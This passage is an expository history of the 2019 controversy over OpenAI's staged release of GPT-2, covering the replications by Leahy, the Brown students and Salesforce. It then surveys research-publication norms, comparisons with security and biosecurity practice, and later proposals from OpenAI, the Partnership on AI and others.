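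Leahy next spoke with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that studies how to build a superintelligent AI safely. Leahy greatly admired its work. Shlegeris conceded that publishing the model would probably do little direct harm, but he was worried about much more powerful systems that someone might build later. The developer of such a system would need time to make it safe, and might not take that time if it expected others to overtake it. OpenAI's staged release was an early attempt to make caution normal, and Leahy was about to undermine it.

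Leahy changed his mind immediately. He told Shevlane that he did not want to become the "famous case" of the first person to break the norm. On 13 June Leahy posted that he would keep the model to himself. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong named after his post, includes extracts in which he still defended most of what he had written about GPT-2. But he now wanted researchers to be able to postpone a release without ridicule, even if their fears turned out to be wrong.

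Clark's argument depended on GPT-2 being dangerous, and Leahy could weigh the evidence for that as well as anyone. Shlegeris's argument held even if GPT-2 was harmless, so it could persuade someone who thought it was. That also makes the argument easy to abuse, because if others should respect every request for time, a laboratory could ask for time for commercial reasons. Leahy had at first suspected OpenAI of doing this. One participant on LessWrong also questioned whether it is good for only well-funded organisations to have the best models.

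It then turned out that Leahy's model was poor. OpenAI helped him to evaluate it, and he published the results in *Addendum* on the day he announced his decision. The comparison used perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives a test passage of n words the probability p(x), then

perplexity = p(x)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. On LAMBADA, the test of long passages, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and Leahy's model 109.5. On another test, they scored 36.5 and 202.3. Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which had been public since February. He admitted to several beginner's mistakes, such as letting test material get into the training data.

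So Leahy's decision kept very little out of circulation. A sceptic on LessWrong suggested that it was purely symbolic, and that a principled refusal was the most flattering way out for someone whose model did not work. The writer who had opened the discussion replied that an hour of friendly attention from OpenAI had not changed Leahy's plans, which is hard to explain if he mainly wanted approval. Leahy thought the model's flaws were easy to fix and that someone could save a good deal of computation by starting from his weights. Zellers, who led the Grover project, agreed that Leahy had got nearly everything right and mostly needed more data. Zellers also argued that if an undergraduate could get this far, that reflected badly on staged release.

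The persuasion worked partly by luck. Shlegeris confirmed that he talked to Leahy only because Leahy had gone public. If Leahy had just written privately to OpenAI, as one participant on LessWrong thought he should have, he would have heard only the argument that failed to convince him.

### The copies that went online

On 20 August 2019, OpenAI wrote that coordination was "difficult, but possible" and noted that nobody had yet publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released one.

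*OpenGPT-2* describes how Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues copied GPT-2. They took the training code that the Grover team had published, changed it to match GPT-2's training task, and kept most of the settings. For data, they collected pages linked from Reddit, following OpenAI's paper where it described the method. They estimated that one training run cost about $50,000. Shevlane adds that the whole project used about $500,000 worth of free computing, because the students trained ten slightly different models, the first of which turned out to be the best. Gokaslan thought that someone willing to spend more than a month training a single model could have done it for under $10,000. On most tests of prediction, their model was slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774M version that OpenAI had just released.

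The students gave two reasons for publishing. Neither of them had worked on language models before, so they assumed that plenty of others could also copy GPT-2. They also agreed with Zellers that a large language model is the best tool for detecting text from similar models. Few people with their skills also had half a million dollars of free computing, which weakens the first reason. When a reader pointed this out, the students removed the figure from their post because they thought it gave a misleading impression of the cost.

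The two people whose release would end OpenAI's delay had tried several times to reach the OpenAI researchers behind GPT-2 with technical questions, and got no answer. They never spoke to OpenAI's policy team about their plan to release the model. During this time, OpenAI was finding it hard to work out whom to contact at other organisations. A reply might not have changed the pair's plans, but Leahy, who did get one, was on the phone to the policy team within a day.

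Their dataset remained in use after the dispute. Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) put its downloads at nearly 500,000 a month.

In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2. A user can tell CTRL what kind of text to write, such as a post in the style of Reddit's conspiracy-theory forum. Critics of OpenAI had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use to a propagandist, and CTRL partly removed that obstacle. Salesforce asked users not to promote violence or hatred with it, but acknowledged in its paper that the request had no legal force.

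Salesforce justified the release at length, arguing that other scientists needed the model to check the results and develop defences, and that researchers' voluntary restraint was not enough to govern misuse. It did not contact OpenAI's policy team but consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies. OpenAI had been working with the Partnership since June on guidance about publication, and Solaiman and colleagues list Salesforce's decision to release CTRL as an early trial of a process based on that work.

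### Google's interest in copies

Leahy, the Brown students, the Grover team and Salesforce all trained their models on Google's cloud computers. Google makes its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and rents out time on them. It also lent them to researchers for free through a programme called the TensorFlow Research Cloud.

Leahy told Shevlane that his first machines did not have enough memory for the full model and that he had basically given up. When the programme's staff asked for feedback on the hardware, he mentioned that he was trying to build GPT-2 and would need a whole "pod", a large cluster of linked TPUs. They offered him one, and he guessed that someone at Google found the whole thing funny.

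Gokaslan had a more convincing explanation. Programmers have to adapt the code for a large model to a particular kind of chip. For some months it was much easier to train a GPT-2 on TPUs than on NVIDIA's processors, and every copy trained on TPUs was publicity for that advantage. Researchers who later built on that code would also tend to stay with Google, because switching meant rewriting it. NVIDIA had the same motive. Its research chief has said that part of its research is meant to create demand for its products. This may be why it published Megatron's code, which people would run on its processors, and saw less reason to publish the weights.

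When Google gave the Brown students computing time, the head of the programme asked them to release the model quietly. Leahy's announcement had attracted too much attention, and Google did not want press reports that it was giving away "dangerous compute".

OpenAI might have learned more from one supplier, Google's cloud business, than from writing to laboratories one at a time. Google's cloud staff knew of at least four groups training models the size of GPT-2, including all three that released one before OpenAI did: the Brown students, the Grover team and Salesforce. But the staff had a commercial reason to help these projects.

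### Quiet decisions at the largest companies

Researchers elsewhere at Google were becoming more cautious. In January 2020 a team there announced a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on social media conversations, and withheld the weights while it evaluated the risks and benefits of sharing them. Microsoft announced a language model with 17 billion parameters in early 2020 and did not share it either. Microsoft had published the weights of an earlier chatbot, trained on Reddit conversations, but left out a small piece of code needed to produce replies. This was a weak precaution, since other programmers had written replacements and one of the chatbot's authors linked to them. Facebook withheld a poker program that played better than the best humans, because people could have used it to cheat online.

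Shevlane attributes all of these decisions to concern about risk. The companies made them without the publicity that OpenAI had sought, and none of the researchers involved agreed to an interview. For Microsoft's large model, the evidence of motive comes from a senior member of OpenAI, who had reason to think that others had followed OpenAI's example. A company may also keep a model private because it is worth money.

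Shevlane argues that companies conformed more readily than universities because they have the means to. Their managers can stop a paper before publication, and they employ lawyers, press officers and policy staff to consider such matters. OpenAI's policy staff were in touch with their counterparts at other companies, for instance at Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, but had no counterparts at university computer laboratories.

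### Four to seven months

Shevlane estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2. He calls staged release a partial success, because several groups followed OpenAI's lead while others knowingly undermined it. The dates fit his range. Grover's largest generator became available by e-mail, after a cursory check, three and a half months after OpenAI's announcement. The Brown model appeared after a little over six months and CTRL after about seven. OpenAI didn't release the full GPT-2 until November, almost eleven weeks after a near equivalent became public.

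Some of that delay would have happened without cooperation, because copying the model took money and work. The best evidence that restraint lengthened the delay comes from Hugging Face and Facebook. If either had published a comparable model in May or June, the delay would have ended two or three months earlier. It is uncertain whether either would have done so, because Hugging Face never gave the size of its model and Facebook might have withheld its own anyway.

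Those months mattered little to a government, which could have rented the machines Leahy borrowed to have a model in the spring. Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release to delay mainly people with limited or moderate skills and resources.

Several researchers thought at the time that the copies had made staged release pointless. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quotes Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, who did not find the approach particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate. Cohen argued that it had slowed research on countermeasures more than it had slowed replication. But although the model was easy to replicate, nobody put a comparable one online for everyone until late August, so OpenAI did cause some delay.

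It is harder to show that the delay did any good. Five years after helping to make the decision, Clark (2024) wrote in *Import AI 375* that everything on OpenAI's list of feared misuses had happened, but mostly much later and with significantly better systems. Misuse spread once anyone could operate a model through a simple website, and GPT-2 was never that easy to use. If Clark is right, a few months' delay in 2019 probably prevented very little harm.

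Clark also suspects that OpenAI provoked some people into replicating the model by withholding it, and Leahy's account of his motives supports this. This does not count against Shevlane's estimate, because there would have been no delay at all if OpenAI had published the weights in February. But withholding the model lost OpenAI goodwill, which a laboratory needs when it asks others to wait.

Any such delay is also bound to be short, because each fall in the price of training adds to the number of groups that have to agree to it. Clark doubles the usual estimate of GPT-2's training cost to $100,000, to be safe, and puts the cost in 2024 at no more than $500. That is a 200-fold fall in five years, or nearly threefold a year.

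Huyen did see some value in the precedent, since later developers would know that staged release was an option. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reports that OpenAI now describes its handling of GPT-2 as too cautious for the model's apparent power, and that it attributes this caution to a belief that very capable AI would arrive in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who took part in the decision and later led OpenAI's policy research, replied that this belief had played no part in it. He said that OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, and that many security experts had thanked it for doing so.

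## Why there were few norms for sharing in 2019

AI researchers in 2019 had no common rule for deciding whether to share a model. Connor Leahy decided what to do with his copy of GPT-2 after a call with a stranger, and Salesforce decided after working through a list of questions. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) quotes the machine-learning researcher Stephen Merity on responsible disclosure: "None of us have any consensus on what we're doing." Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, found many new ethical guidelines for AI but only a few that allowed for limited publication. She names OpenAI's charter, a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that OpenAI helped to write, and a checklist by an expert group of the European Union.

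### Openness without a rule for exceptions

Researchers expected one another to publish but had never agreed on when someone should not. Anyone who withheld a model for safety reasons therefore seemed to be breaking a rule rather than using a recognised exception. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, find the same gap in the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 set of principles for responsible AI. One principle calls for restricting access when misuse is very likely and would endanger public health or safety, while another says that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all". A researcher with a risky model could therefore cite the declaration to justify either withholding or publishing it.

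Careers also depended on publishing. Shevlane notes that advertisements for research jobs often ask for first-author papers at leading conferences, and that companies and universities look at publications when they promote people. The Partnership on AI describes how such incentives could put cautious researchers at a disadvantage. A team might decide that publishing its training data would be irresponsible, and a conference might then reject the paper because it requires all data to be public. A researcher who keeps quiet about a risky discovery may never get credit for it.

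The custom of publishing openly was looser than the dispute over GPT-2 suggested. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that few researchers or laboratories always published everything needed to run or copy their systems, often for practical or commercial reasons. Google said in 2019 that it reviewed research for possible abuse before releasing it. So researchers already tolerated exceptions, including Google's and Facebook's private datasets, but they had not agreed on one for safety. Their attachment to openness does not fully explain why.

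### A scattered field

A norm is easier to establish among a few organisations that deal with one another regularly. Shevlane reports that the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted over 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations. Even Google, one of the largest contributors to the field, had only 178 of the nearly 2,000 papers that year at NeurIPS, another leading conference. An agreement among the best-known companies would have left out hundreds of smaller groups.

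These figures count groups that could write a paper, but far fewer could train a large language model. At least eight groups are known to have trained models similar to GPT-2 in 2019, few enough to gather in one meeting. But nobody could have identified them all in advance, because they included an undergraduate in Munich and two students who had never worked on language models.

Many of the people involved also had no boss who could tell them to delay publication. At ICML 2020, 54% of papers had only academic authors, 8% had only industry authors, and the rest had both. Universities, unlike companies, have little power to hold back a paper. A European doctoral student told Shevlane that a company can say, "I'm paying you $200,000 a year, this is the least you can ...".

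Authority of this kind helps a laboratory carry out a policy only if its managers want the policy. Salesforce published its model despite having all the usual corporate controls, while Leahy, who had no employer to restrain him, withheld his. The mostly academic Grover team also withheld its largest generator for almost four months. The weak authority of universities better explains why nobody could enforce a norm on them than why no norm existed.

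### Picking out the dangerous model

To justify withholding a model, a developer has to identify something it can do that is both risky and not already widely available. Shevlane calls this the identification problem. Such capabilities are hard to identify in machine learning because progress usually comes in small steps, which he attributes partly to how researchers earn credit. The first and last authors of a paper get most of the credit, so most members of a large team that spends years on one project get little. A researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, contrasted this with Gmail, whose makers never have to be listed in order of contribution. Researchers therefore write many short papers, each adding a little to the last.

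Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, call this the "slow drip problem". They add that two pieces of research that seem innocent can become dangerous in combination, and that the legitimate goal of a whole field is sometimes open to abuse. For example, a program that converses convincingly can support people or manipulate them. An employee of the Partnership on AI admitted to Shevlane that they had no good answer for when an incremental improvement becomes too risky to publish.

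The need to point to a new danger also narrowed the discussion. OpenAI concentrated on GPT-2's ability to write because public models such as BERT were clearly worse at it. Language models can also sort and search text, which is useful for surveillance. But GPT-2 was at best slightly better than BERT at such tasks, so withholding it for that reason would have achieved almost nothing. Looking only for new dangers can lead developers to overlook an old one that has been growing for years.

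Still, people can agree on a somewhat arbitrary limit when danger increases gradually, as they do with speed limits. Shevlane considers GPT-2 an unusually good candidate for staged release because the quality of its text was new, even though its methods were not. The model's small lead on a standard test was little evidence of whether its text had become good enough to deceive someone.

Any developer who did identify a danger then had to persuade colleagues that it was not boasting. A model usually has to be new and powerful to pose a new danger, so a developer who warns about one is also claiming an achievement. University researchers already thought that company laboratories were better at publicity and received more than their share of citations, and many took OpenAI's warning as an attempt to claim a breakthrough. Zachary Lipton, a prominent critic cited by Whittlestone and Ovadya, suggested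 that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype.

A developer could avoid suspicion of hype by saying nothing, as Google and Microsoft largely did when they withheld models in early 2020. But when a company withholds a model quietly, others don't learn its reasons or how it weighed them, so they have little to imitate. OpenAI put up with the accusation of hype partly because it wanted to start a public discussion. One researcher quoted by Shevlane thought OpenAI had made the right decision but explained it badly, to the wrong audience.

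### Private work, uncertain risks and little visible harm

Unpublished work was kept private by custom and by contract. Company employees often sign non-disclosure agreements, and Solaiman and colleagues accept that this privacy is legitimate, though it had hidden other groups' copies of GPT-2 from them. It also kept people from learning how others had made their decisions. Before Salesforce released its model CTRL, staff at the Partnership on AI gave it a list of questions about possible consequences. Salesforce had them sign non-disclosure agreements, and one of them was at first unsure how much they could tell Shevlane about the process. When he asked Salesforce for its answers, he was told that they were confidential, so the next developer could reuse the questions but not see how anyone had answered them.

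Confidentiality was an obstacle, but contracts can allow exceptions. Software companies guard their code closely and still exchange reports of security flaws. AI companies had not yet arranged anything similar. Rivals also have to consider competition law before they discuss their plans.

Developers had no agreed way to measure the risk of misuse, so even with full information, two careful developers could have reached opposite decisions. Solaiman and colleagues found it difficult to weigh harms against benefits before publication. They divided possible abusers into people with few skills, people able to build a tool such as a spam program, and well-funded groups such as those working for states. They watched online forums and saw some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly by people who understood little about machine learning, which had declined by mid-May. Watching forums could detect the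 first two kinds of abuser but was poorly suited to finding a government agency.

Crootof suggests ten factors that a developer might weigh, including who could be hurt, how badly, how soon, whether the damage is reversible, and what the public loses if the work stays private. She does not say how much each should count. Ovadya and Whittlestone break the route to harm into stages: a malicious person has to learn that a technique exists, manage to put it to use, and find it worth continuing. One can write this as a product of probabilities:

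P(sustained misuse) = P(aware) × P(able to use it, if aware) × P(continues, if able)

Suppose a developer guesses 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.03, or 3%. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true figure could be from about 0.4% to 24%. Most people would probably publish at 0.4%, and many would hesitate at 24%.

The precautions can also conflict. If a developer warns the press that criminals could clone voices, it may give some criminals the idea, but if it keeps quiet, telephone companies have less reason to build defences.

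However, people often make rules about risks they cannot measure precisely. They can instead agree on who decides and what the decision-maker must consider. AI researchers had not agreed on these things either, and Crootof leaves open whether the research team, its institution, an independent board or a government should decide.

No disaster had forced AI laboratories to create norms for sharing models. OpenAI found minimal evidence that anyone was planning to misuse GPT-2, and people seldom accept new restrictions to prevent a harm they have not seen. But related techniques had already caused harm. Ovadya and Whittlestone cite face-swapped videos used to harass journalists, a financial crime involving synthetic voices, and an alleged spy with a computer-generated face. None of these cases led to a general rule about releasing models.

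They also warn against taking comfort from the absence of misuse, because it does not show how close misuse is. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expression in a video, had existed for three years without becoming an easy-to-use product. Generating realistic faces by computer, by contrast, had required some technical skill for over a year until websites let anyone do it instantly.

Scientists have sometimes acted before any harm occurred. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and, as Shevlane recounts, urged colleagues not to publish on the subject, years before anyone had built a bomb. Szilard feared a specific weapon, and Nazi Germany gave his colleagues a reason to take him seriously, whereas AI researchers in 2019 disagreed about what the main danger was.

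### Computer security, the life sciences and genomics

In computer security, people who find a flaw customarily tell the product's maker before the public, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Institutions known as coordination centres support this custom. If many products share the flaw, or the maker does not respond, a centre can find the right people and pass on the report. The prospect of publication gives the maker a reason to act quickly.

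This system began as a response to an emergency and took years to develop. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer and disrupted much of the early internet. After researchers at Berkeley recovered the worm's code, the US Department of Defense reportedly encouraged them not to publish it. DARPA, the department's research agency, then funded a centre to coordinate defences. Shevlane dates the field's struggle over disclosure from the late 1980s to the 2000s, so AI researchers in 2019 were at roughly the same stage as security researchers three decades earlier.

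AI researchers could have set up a coordination centre, but it would often have had nobody to send its reports to. The Partnership on AI gives the example of realistic fake video, which exploits human eyesight rather than a fault in a product. A developer could warn researchers who work on detection, but somebody would have to check their credentials, since anyone can claim to do such work. The developer would also struggle to look for the right people without revealing what it had made.

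The disclosure timetable used in computer security does not carry over well to AI either. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, criticised OpenAI's delay of several months, noting that security researchers often wait only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe caution that such comparisons assume a problem can be repaired quickly. They cite a security flaw from 2003, when a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, so a month's warning would not have helped most landlords much.

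Life scientists had a government panel to consult. The attacks of September 2001 had made bioterrorism a pressing worry. In 2004, the National Academy of Sciences reported on the dangers of biotechnology research, and the US government responded by setting up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The board's best-known case began in 2011, when two teams wrote papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. H5N1 rarely infects people but kills many of those it infects. The board advised against publishing the papers in full, and the US government agreed. Governments discussed the matter at the World Health Organization, and the journal *Nature* considered removing parts of one paper. The board withdrew its objection in March 2012, after the teams revised their papers, and both were published that year.

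The board could only advise, but its advice had influence because the government had funded the research and the journals were willing to wait. AI researchers had no such board, and Shevlane considers the absence of governments from publication decisions the most striking difference between AI and the other fields he compares. Companies developed the largest models with their own money. Journals would also have had less power to delay publication, because AI researchers routinely post papers and models online.

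Biologists can also sort much of their work by risk before they begin. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes safety levels for laboratories, so a team that wants to study Ebola knows that it needs an airlock and special clothing. A similar scale for language models would have been hard to write in 2019, because developers often discovered what a model could do only after training it, and the same model could serve many purposes.

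But the life sciences had not solved the problem. In 2018 a journal published a method for synthesising horsepox, although microbiologists feared it could help someone recreate smallpox. Ovadya and Whittlestone recommend borrowing from biology and computer security, but say they did not examine how widely either field follows its own procedures or whether those procedures do more good than harm.

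Genomics offered the closest comparison with pre-release sharing, because its procedures govern who may see sensitive material rather than whether to publish it. Genetic data can reveal a person's identity and health, so archives often release it only to approved researchers. To get data from dbGaP, a large archive run by the US National Institutes of Health, a researcher submits a request describing the project, co-signed by an official at their institution. A committee checks that the project fits what the participants consented to. Approved researchers promise not to identify anyone or pass the data on, and must renew their access every year.

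Solaiman and colleagues mentioned genomics when they suggested that developers could vet people once and then give them several models on the same terms. Much of the genomics approach could have carried over to AI. Universities already had officials who signed access agreements, and a standing committee with a standard contract would have spared OpenAI from negotiating with each partner separately. A single developer could have started the scheme without an agreement among rival laboratories.

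The committee's main test would not have worked for language models, because it depends on participants' consent. The people a model might harm have not signed forms setting out its acceptable uses, so reviewers would have had to judge each project's risks themselves, without an agreed way to measure them. Standard terms would also not have applied to groups that trained their own models.

### Researchers who preferred no restrictions

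Many researchers did not see the lack of restrictive norms as a failure. A senior researcher at a large company told Shevlane that they could not think of a model that would do more harm than good, because knowledge is beneficial in the end. Shevlane replies that a trained model is also a tool people can use, and that its developers often understand little about how it works. For example, publishing the weights of a surveillance system does far more to spread the use of surveillance than to improve people's understanding of it.

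Others thought that preventing misuse was someone else's job. One American researcher called it "a policy problem", arguing that researchers cannot control how people use a model. Salesforce's researchers developed this view in a paper, estimating that training GPT-2 had cost $250,000 (other estimates were nearer $50,000), whereas adapting BERT to a new task cost about $3. They argued that because so many people could cheaply change a published model, its effects would depend mainly on what happened after release. A member of OpenAI's policy team drew the opposite conclusion from the same difference in cost, arguing that if few groups can afford to train a model but almost anyone can adapt it, the decision to publish is the developer's last chance to influence its use. That seems the better inference until an equivalent model is public, at which point Salesforce's argument becomes much stronger.

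The most common objection was that restraint would not work. A doctoral student in Canada, who believed that most AI research could do harm, told Shevlane, "If I don't do it, someone else would." Shevlane and Dafoe think that researchers should set this aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If every group publishes because it expects the others to, they may all end up with a result that none of them wanted. But asking what the whole field should do does not help a developer who knows that a rival will publish next week anyway.

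Restrictions can also do harm. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that they may give a few wealthy laboratories and countries too much control over AI. They may also leave a model's faults undiscovered. A postdoctoral researcher told Shevlane that people learn what a model can do, for good or ill, when many people try different things with it. A doctoral student at Berkeley agreed but said that by the time everyone has found out that a public model is dangerous, "it's too late". Early access for a varied group of outsiders would partly answer this objection to restrictions, though four partners could not replace a research community.

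Shevlane noticed that researchers who opposed new rules usually argued that their field was incapable of restraint, and seldom that AI was harmless. This belief is partly self-fulfilling, since people who expect a norm to fail have little reason to follow it. His interviews cannot show how common the view was, because most of the researchers he emailed never answered, and he suspects that those who did were unusually interested in risk or publishing.

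### Safety as a pretext

Some critics doubted that safety was the real reason for withholding a model. Keeping weights private also keeps them from competitors, and the Partnership on AI describes a scenario in which a business uses social responsibility as a cover for protecting its intellectual property. In 2019 OpenAI was moving away from its non-profit structure and raising money, which made people more suspicious. Outsiders could not easily check the safety claim, because they needed the withheld model to test whether it was dangerous.

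Crootof accepts that developers may exaggerate risks for selfish reasons, but she does not think this rules out norms of responsible publication. A developer can withhold a model and still explain what it does and why it is being withheld. Others can then compare the commercial advantages of secrecy with the credibility of the stated fears. If the reasons "don't pass the laugh test", critics can say so in public, which will help define the reasons the community accepts. She adds that no norm gets perfect compliance, and that some researchers ignored the norm of openness too.

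Her reply works best when outsiders can check what the developer tells them. In February 2019 they had a paper, some samples and the smallest version of GPT-2, which was enough to have an argument but not to test the full model. Independent researchers with early access could have tested it, but their findings would have been less convincing if the developer had chosen the researchers and could veto their papers, as OpenAI could on safety grounds. Whittlestone and Ovadya would prefer that established institutions oversee such decisions, so that laboratories cannot use the risk of misuse as an excuse.

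A laboratory that can block papers because they are risky can also block them because they are embarrassing. In 2020 Google's internal reviewers asked Timnit Gebru, one of its researchers, to hold back a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google said the paper did not meet its academic standards, but many onlookers suspected the company wanted to suppress criticism. Gebru left Google over the dispute.

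Public criticism is least useful when a developer has two genuine motives. In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, while keeping the weights private. Shevlane describes this both as an attempt to make money and as an experiment in preventing misuse. A critic could not refute the safety motive by pointing to the commercial one, because either would have given OpenAI a reason to withhold the weights.

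## Proposals for shared norms

Between 2019 and 2023, researchers, companies and non-profits proposed common rules for deciding such cases. The proposals differ most in who would make the decision. To show the differences, this section asks what each would have required OpenAI to do with the full 1.5B version of GPT-2 in May 2019, although most came too late for OpenAI to follow. At that time, OpenAI had just published the 355M version and was starting to look for research partners, while keeping the 1.5B model to itself.

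### A dinner in March 2019

Within weeks of OpenAI's announcement, the Partnership on AI, the non-profit that later advised Salesforce, co-hosted a dinner with OpenAI for a group of researchers. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes how the guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. They had to decide whether to publish an invention, such as a program that generates video or one that finds security flaws in software, along with its code, training data and trained model.

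A panel could probably only delay publication, not keep anything secret for good, because other laboratories might be close behind and news might leak. Before delaying publication, it would need to ask how long a defence would take to build and whether a few large organisations could put it in place. Many guests also thought it was easier to prevent misuse while designing a project than after finishing it.

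Twenty researchers answered a short survey and split into three groups. One still favoured openness in almost all cases, one thought review before publication might be useful, and one wanted researchers to share risky work within trusted groups. In May, the first group would have wanted OpenAI to publish the full GPT-2, and the second would have asked a panel to decide. The third would have shared the model with trusted researchers, which is roughly what OpenAI did.

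The researchers agreed that if the field restricted publication, it should have common rules instead of letting each organisation write its own. Leibowicz and colleagues call the sample unscientific and do not give the size of each group. Agreeing to have common rules is also easier than agreeing on what they should be.

### OpenAI's three recommendations

Solaiman and colleagues closed OpenAI's November 2019 report with three recommendations. The first was to build frameworks for weighing the benefits of publication against the harms, and to have people from several disciplines and from wider society analyse any system that affects the public. OpenAI did some of this for GPT-2 by talking to companies that disinformation campaigns might target and to activists who work on online abuse. But OpenAI had no agreed method for using what it heard to reach a decision, and the report did not supply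 one.

The second recommendation was to set up legal and technical arrangements for outsiders to help analyse risks. Developers could vet researchers once and then give them several models on the same terms, instead of negotiating each agreement separately. If ten developers each vetted the same thirty teams, they would make 300 checks, while a shared scheme would need thirty. If a pool of vetted researchers had existed in May 2019, OpenAI could have sent them the full model immediately. Solaiman and colleagues added that private sharing should not greatly disadvantage researchers who have little computing power, and that developers should avoid commercial conflicts of interest when sharing models.

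The third proposal was to build channels between organisations, so that laboratories could learn what others were about to publish. Through such a channel, OpenAI might have heard in May about Hugging Face's model and Grover, which appeared at the end of the month. But it probably would not have heard through a channel between organisations about Connor Leahy, who was training his copy of GPT-2 in Munich that spring.

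Some members of the Partnership besides Salesforce also tried processes that grew out of its work with OpenAI on publication norms. For example, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon took advice from one of the Partnership's steering committees when they designed a contest for detecting fake videos. This tested whether rivals could take advice from a shared committee, but none of them had to share an unreleased model.

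### A vote, a menu and a list

Rowan Zellers, who had vetted Grover's applicants, outlined an alternative in The Gradient. A team would upload its risky model to an online repository for research papers. Community members would study the code of a smaller version, and reviewers would then vote on whether to release the full model's weights. Zellers wanted rules that encouraged researchers to publish everything needed to reproduce a result but discouraged them from publishing an attack before a defence existed.

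Under Zellers's proposal, reviewers would have examined the 355M version of GPT-2 and voted on whether to release the 1.5B one. The smaller model would have been a poor guide, since detectors trained on a small GPT-2's text did badly on the large one's. The choice of voters would also have mattered, because machine-learning researchers would probably have voted for release in May, while a panel of disinformation specialists might not have. Zellers admitted that the proposal had problems, and he did not say who would keep the weights safe during the vote.

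Ovadya and Whittlestone did not back any one rule. They set out a menu from which a developer chooses what to release, when, and to whom. The "what" can be anything from an idea described in a paper to a finished program. The "whom" can be the public, people who apply one at a time, people who have passed an audit for a given level of risk, or groups of researchers who already trust one another. The choice of timing alone would have made a difference of several months for the full GPT-2:

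| Rule adopted in May 2019 | Release of the full GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| Publish immediately | May |
| Set a date one month ahead, as is common in computer security | June |
| Reconsider every two months | July at the earliest, then September or November |
| Wait until someone else publishes an equivalent | 22 August |
| Release in stages, as OpenAI did | 5 November |

Waiting until an equivalent model is public is appealing because there is then little left to protect, but it lets the least cautious group decide for everyone.

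Ovadya and Whittlestone also wanted funding for institutions to support these choices. Experts, perhaps paid ones, would assess a project's risks when its researchers asked, and a proper vetting system would replace looking up applicants on Google. They argued that this might make research more open overall, because organisations were already withholding work on their own judgement when they had no procedure to follow. A few companies had adopted measures like these on their own. Synthesia, which makes synthetic video, worked only with clients it had vetted closely. Lyrebird, which cloned voices, made it harder to copy someone's voice without consent by having users read out particular phrases.

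Crootof proposed ten factors that would have widened OpenAI's assessment but left OpenAI to make it. She thought OpenAI had concentrated on deliberate misuse and bias, and she wanted developers to also consider accidents and slow damage to social and political structures. Another factor was whether injured people are likely to learn what happened, trace it to its source and get a remedy. This seemed unlikely for GPT-2, since someone who receives machine-written abuse can rarely tell that a program wrote it, let alone which program. Two other factors favoured release, because OpenAI had found few signs that anyone was planning misuse and the delay hindered people who wanted to build writing aids or detectors. Crootof does not say how to weigh the factors, so OpenAI could have worked through all ten honestly and decided either way.

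### The Partnership's six recommendations

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), published in May after two years of workshops, makes six recommendations, two for each of three groups. Individual researchers should report more about their work and talk openly about its consequences. People who run research groups should review risks early in a project and praise colleagues who point out dangers. Conferences and journals should check that authors have thought seriously about consequences, and should set up a separate process to judge the risk itself.

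Under the Partnership's proposal, ordinary reviewers would judge how well the authors discuss possible harms, much as they judge a summary of earlier research. A separate panel from several disciplines would decide whether the paper was too dangerous to publish as it stood, and could suggest cutting details, releasing in stages or giving the code only to vetted people. Separating the two checks makes sense because authors would learn to leave out the worst dangers if the panel relied only on their account.

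Neither check would have applied to GPT-2, because OpenAI posted the paper on its own website without needing a conference to accept it. The recommendations for researchers would have applied, including one to report how much computing power they used. Outsiders' estimates of GPT-2's training cost differed widely. A published figure would have made it easier to judge who could copy the model, but it would also have helped anyone who wanted to copy it plan a budget.

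Early outside review might have helped most. GPT-2's output had already alarmed OpenAI's staff before the November 2018 midterm elections. If OpenAI had begun recruiting partners then, outside researchers could have had the model in February 2019 instead of starting negotiations in May.

The Partnership left two larger ideas for later work. One was an advisory body like the American biosecurity board, which it hoped the field would consider without waiting for a disaster. The other was a scale of risk levels for AI research. GPT-2 fits at least two of the Partnership's suggested signs of high risk, since it imitated a human ability and could make some activities, such as posting spam, much easier on a large scale. Research rated as high risk would have received more scrutiny but would not necessarily have been delayed.

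NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, had already asked authors in 2020 to state the broader impact of their work and announced a checklist in March 2021. The Partnership built on these measures, so they are not evidence that anyone followed its advice.

### Two boards proposed at Stanford

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access to a model. When a developer makes that choice itself, others may suspect it of rewarding friends or managing its publicity. The people it chooses may also worry about losing access if they publish something unflattering.

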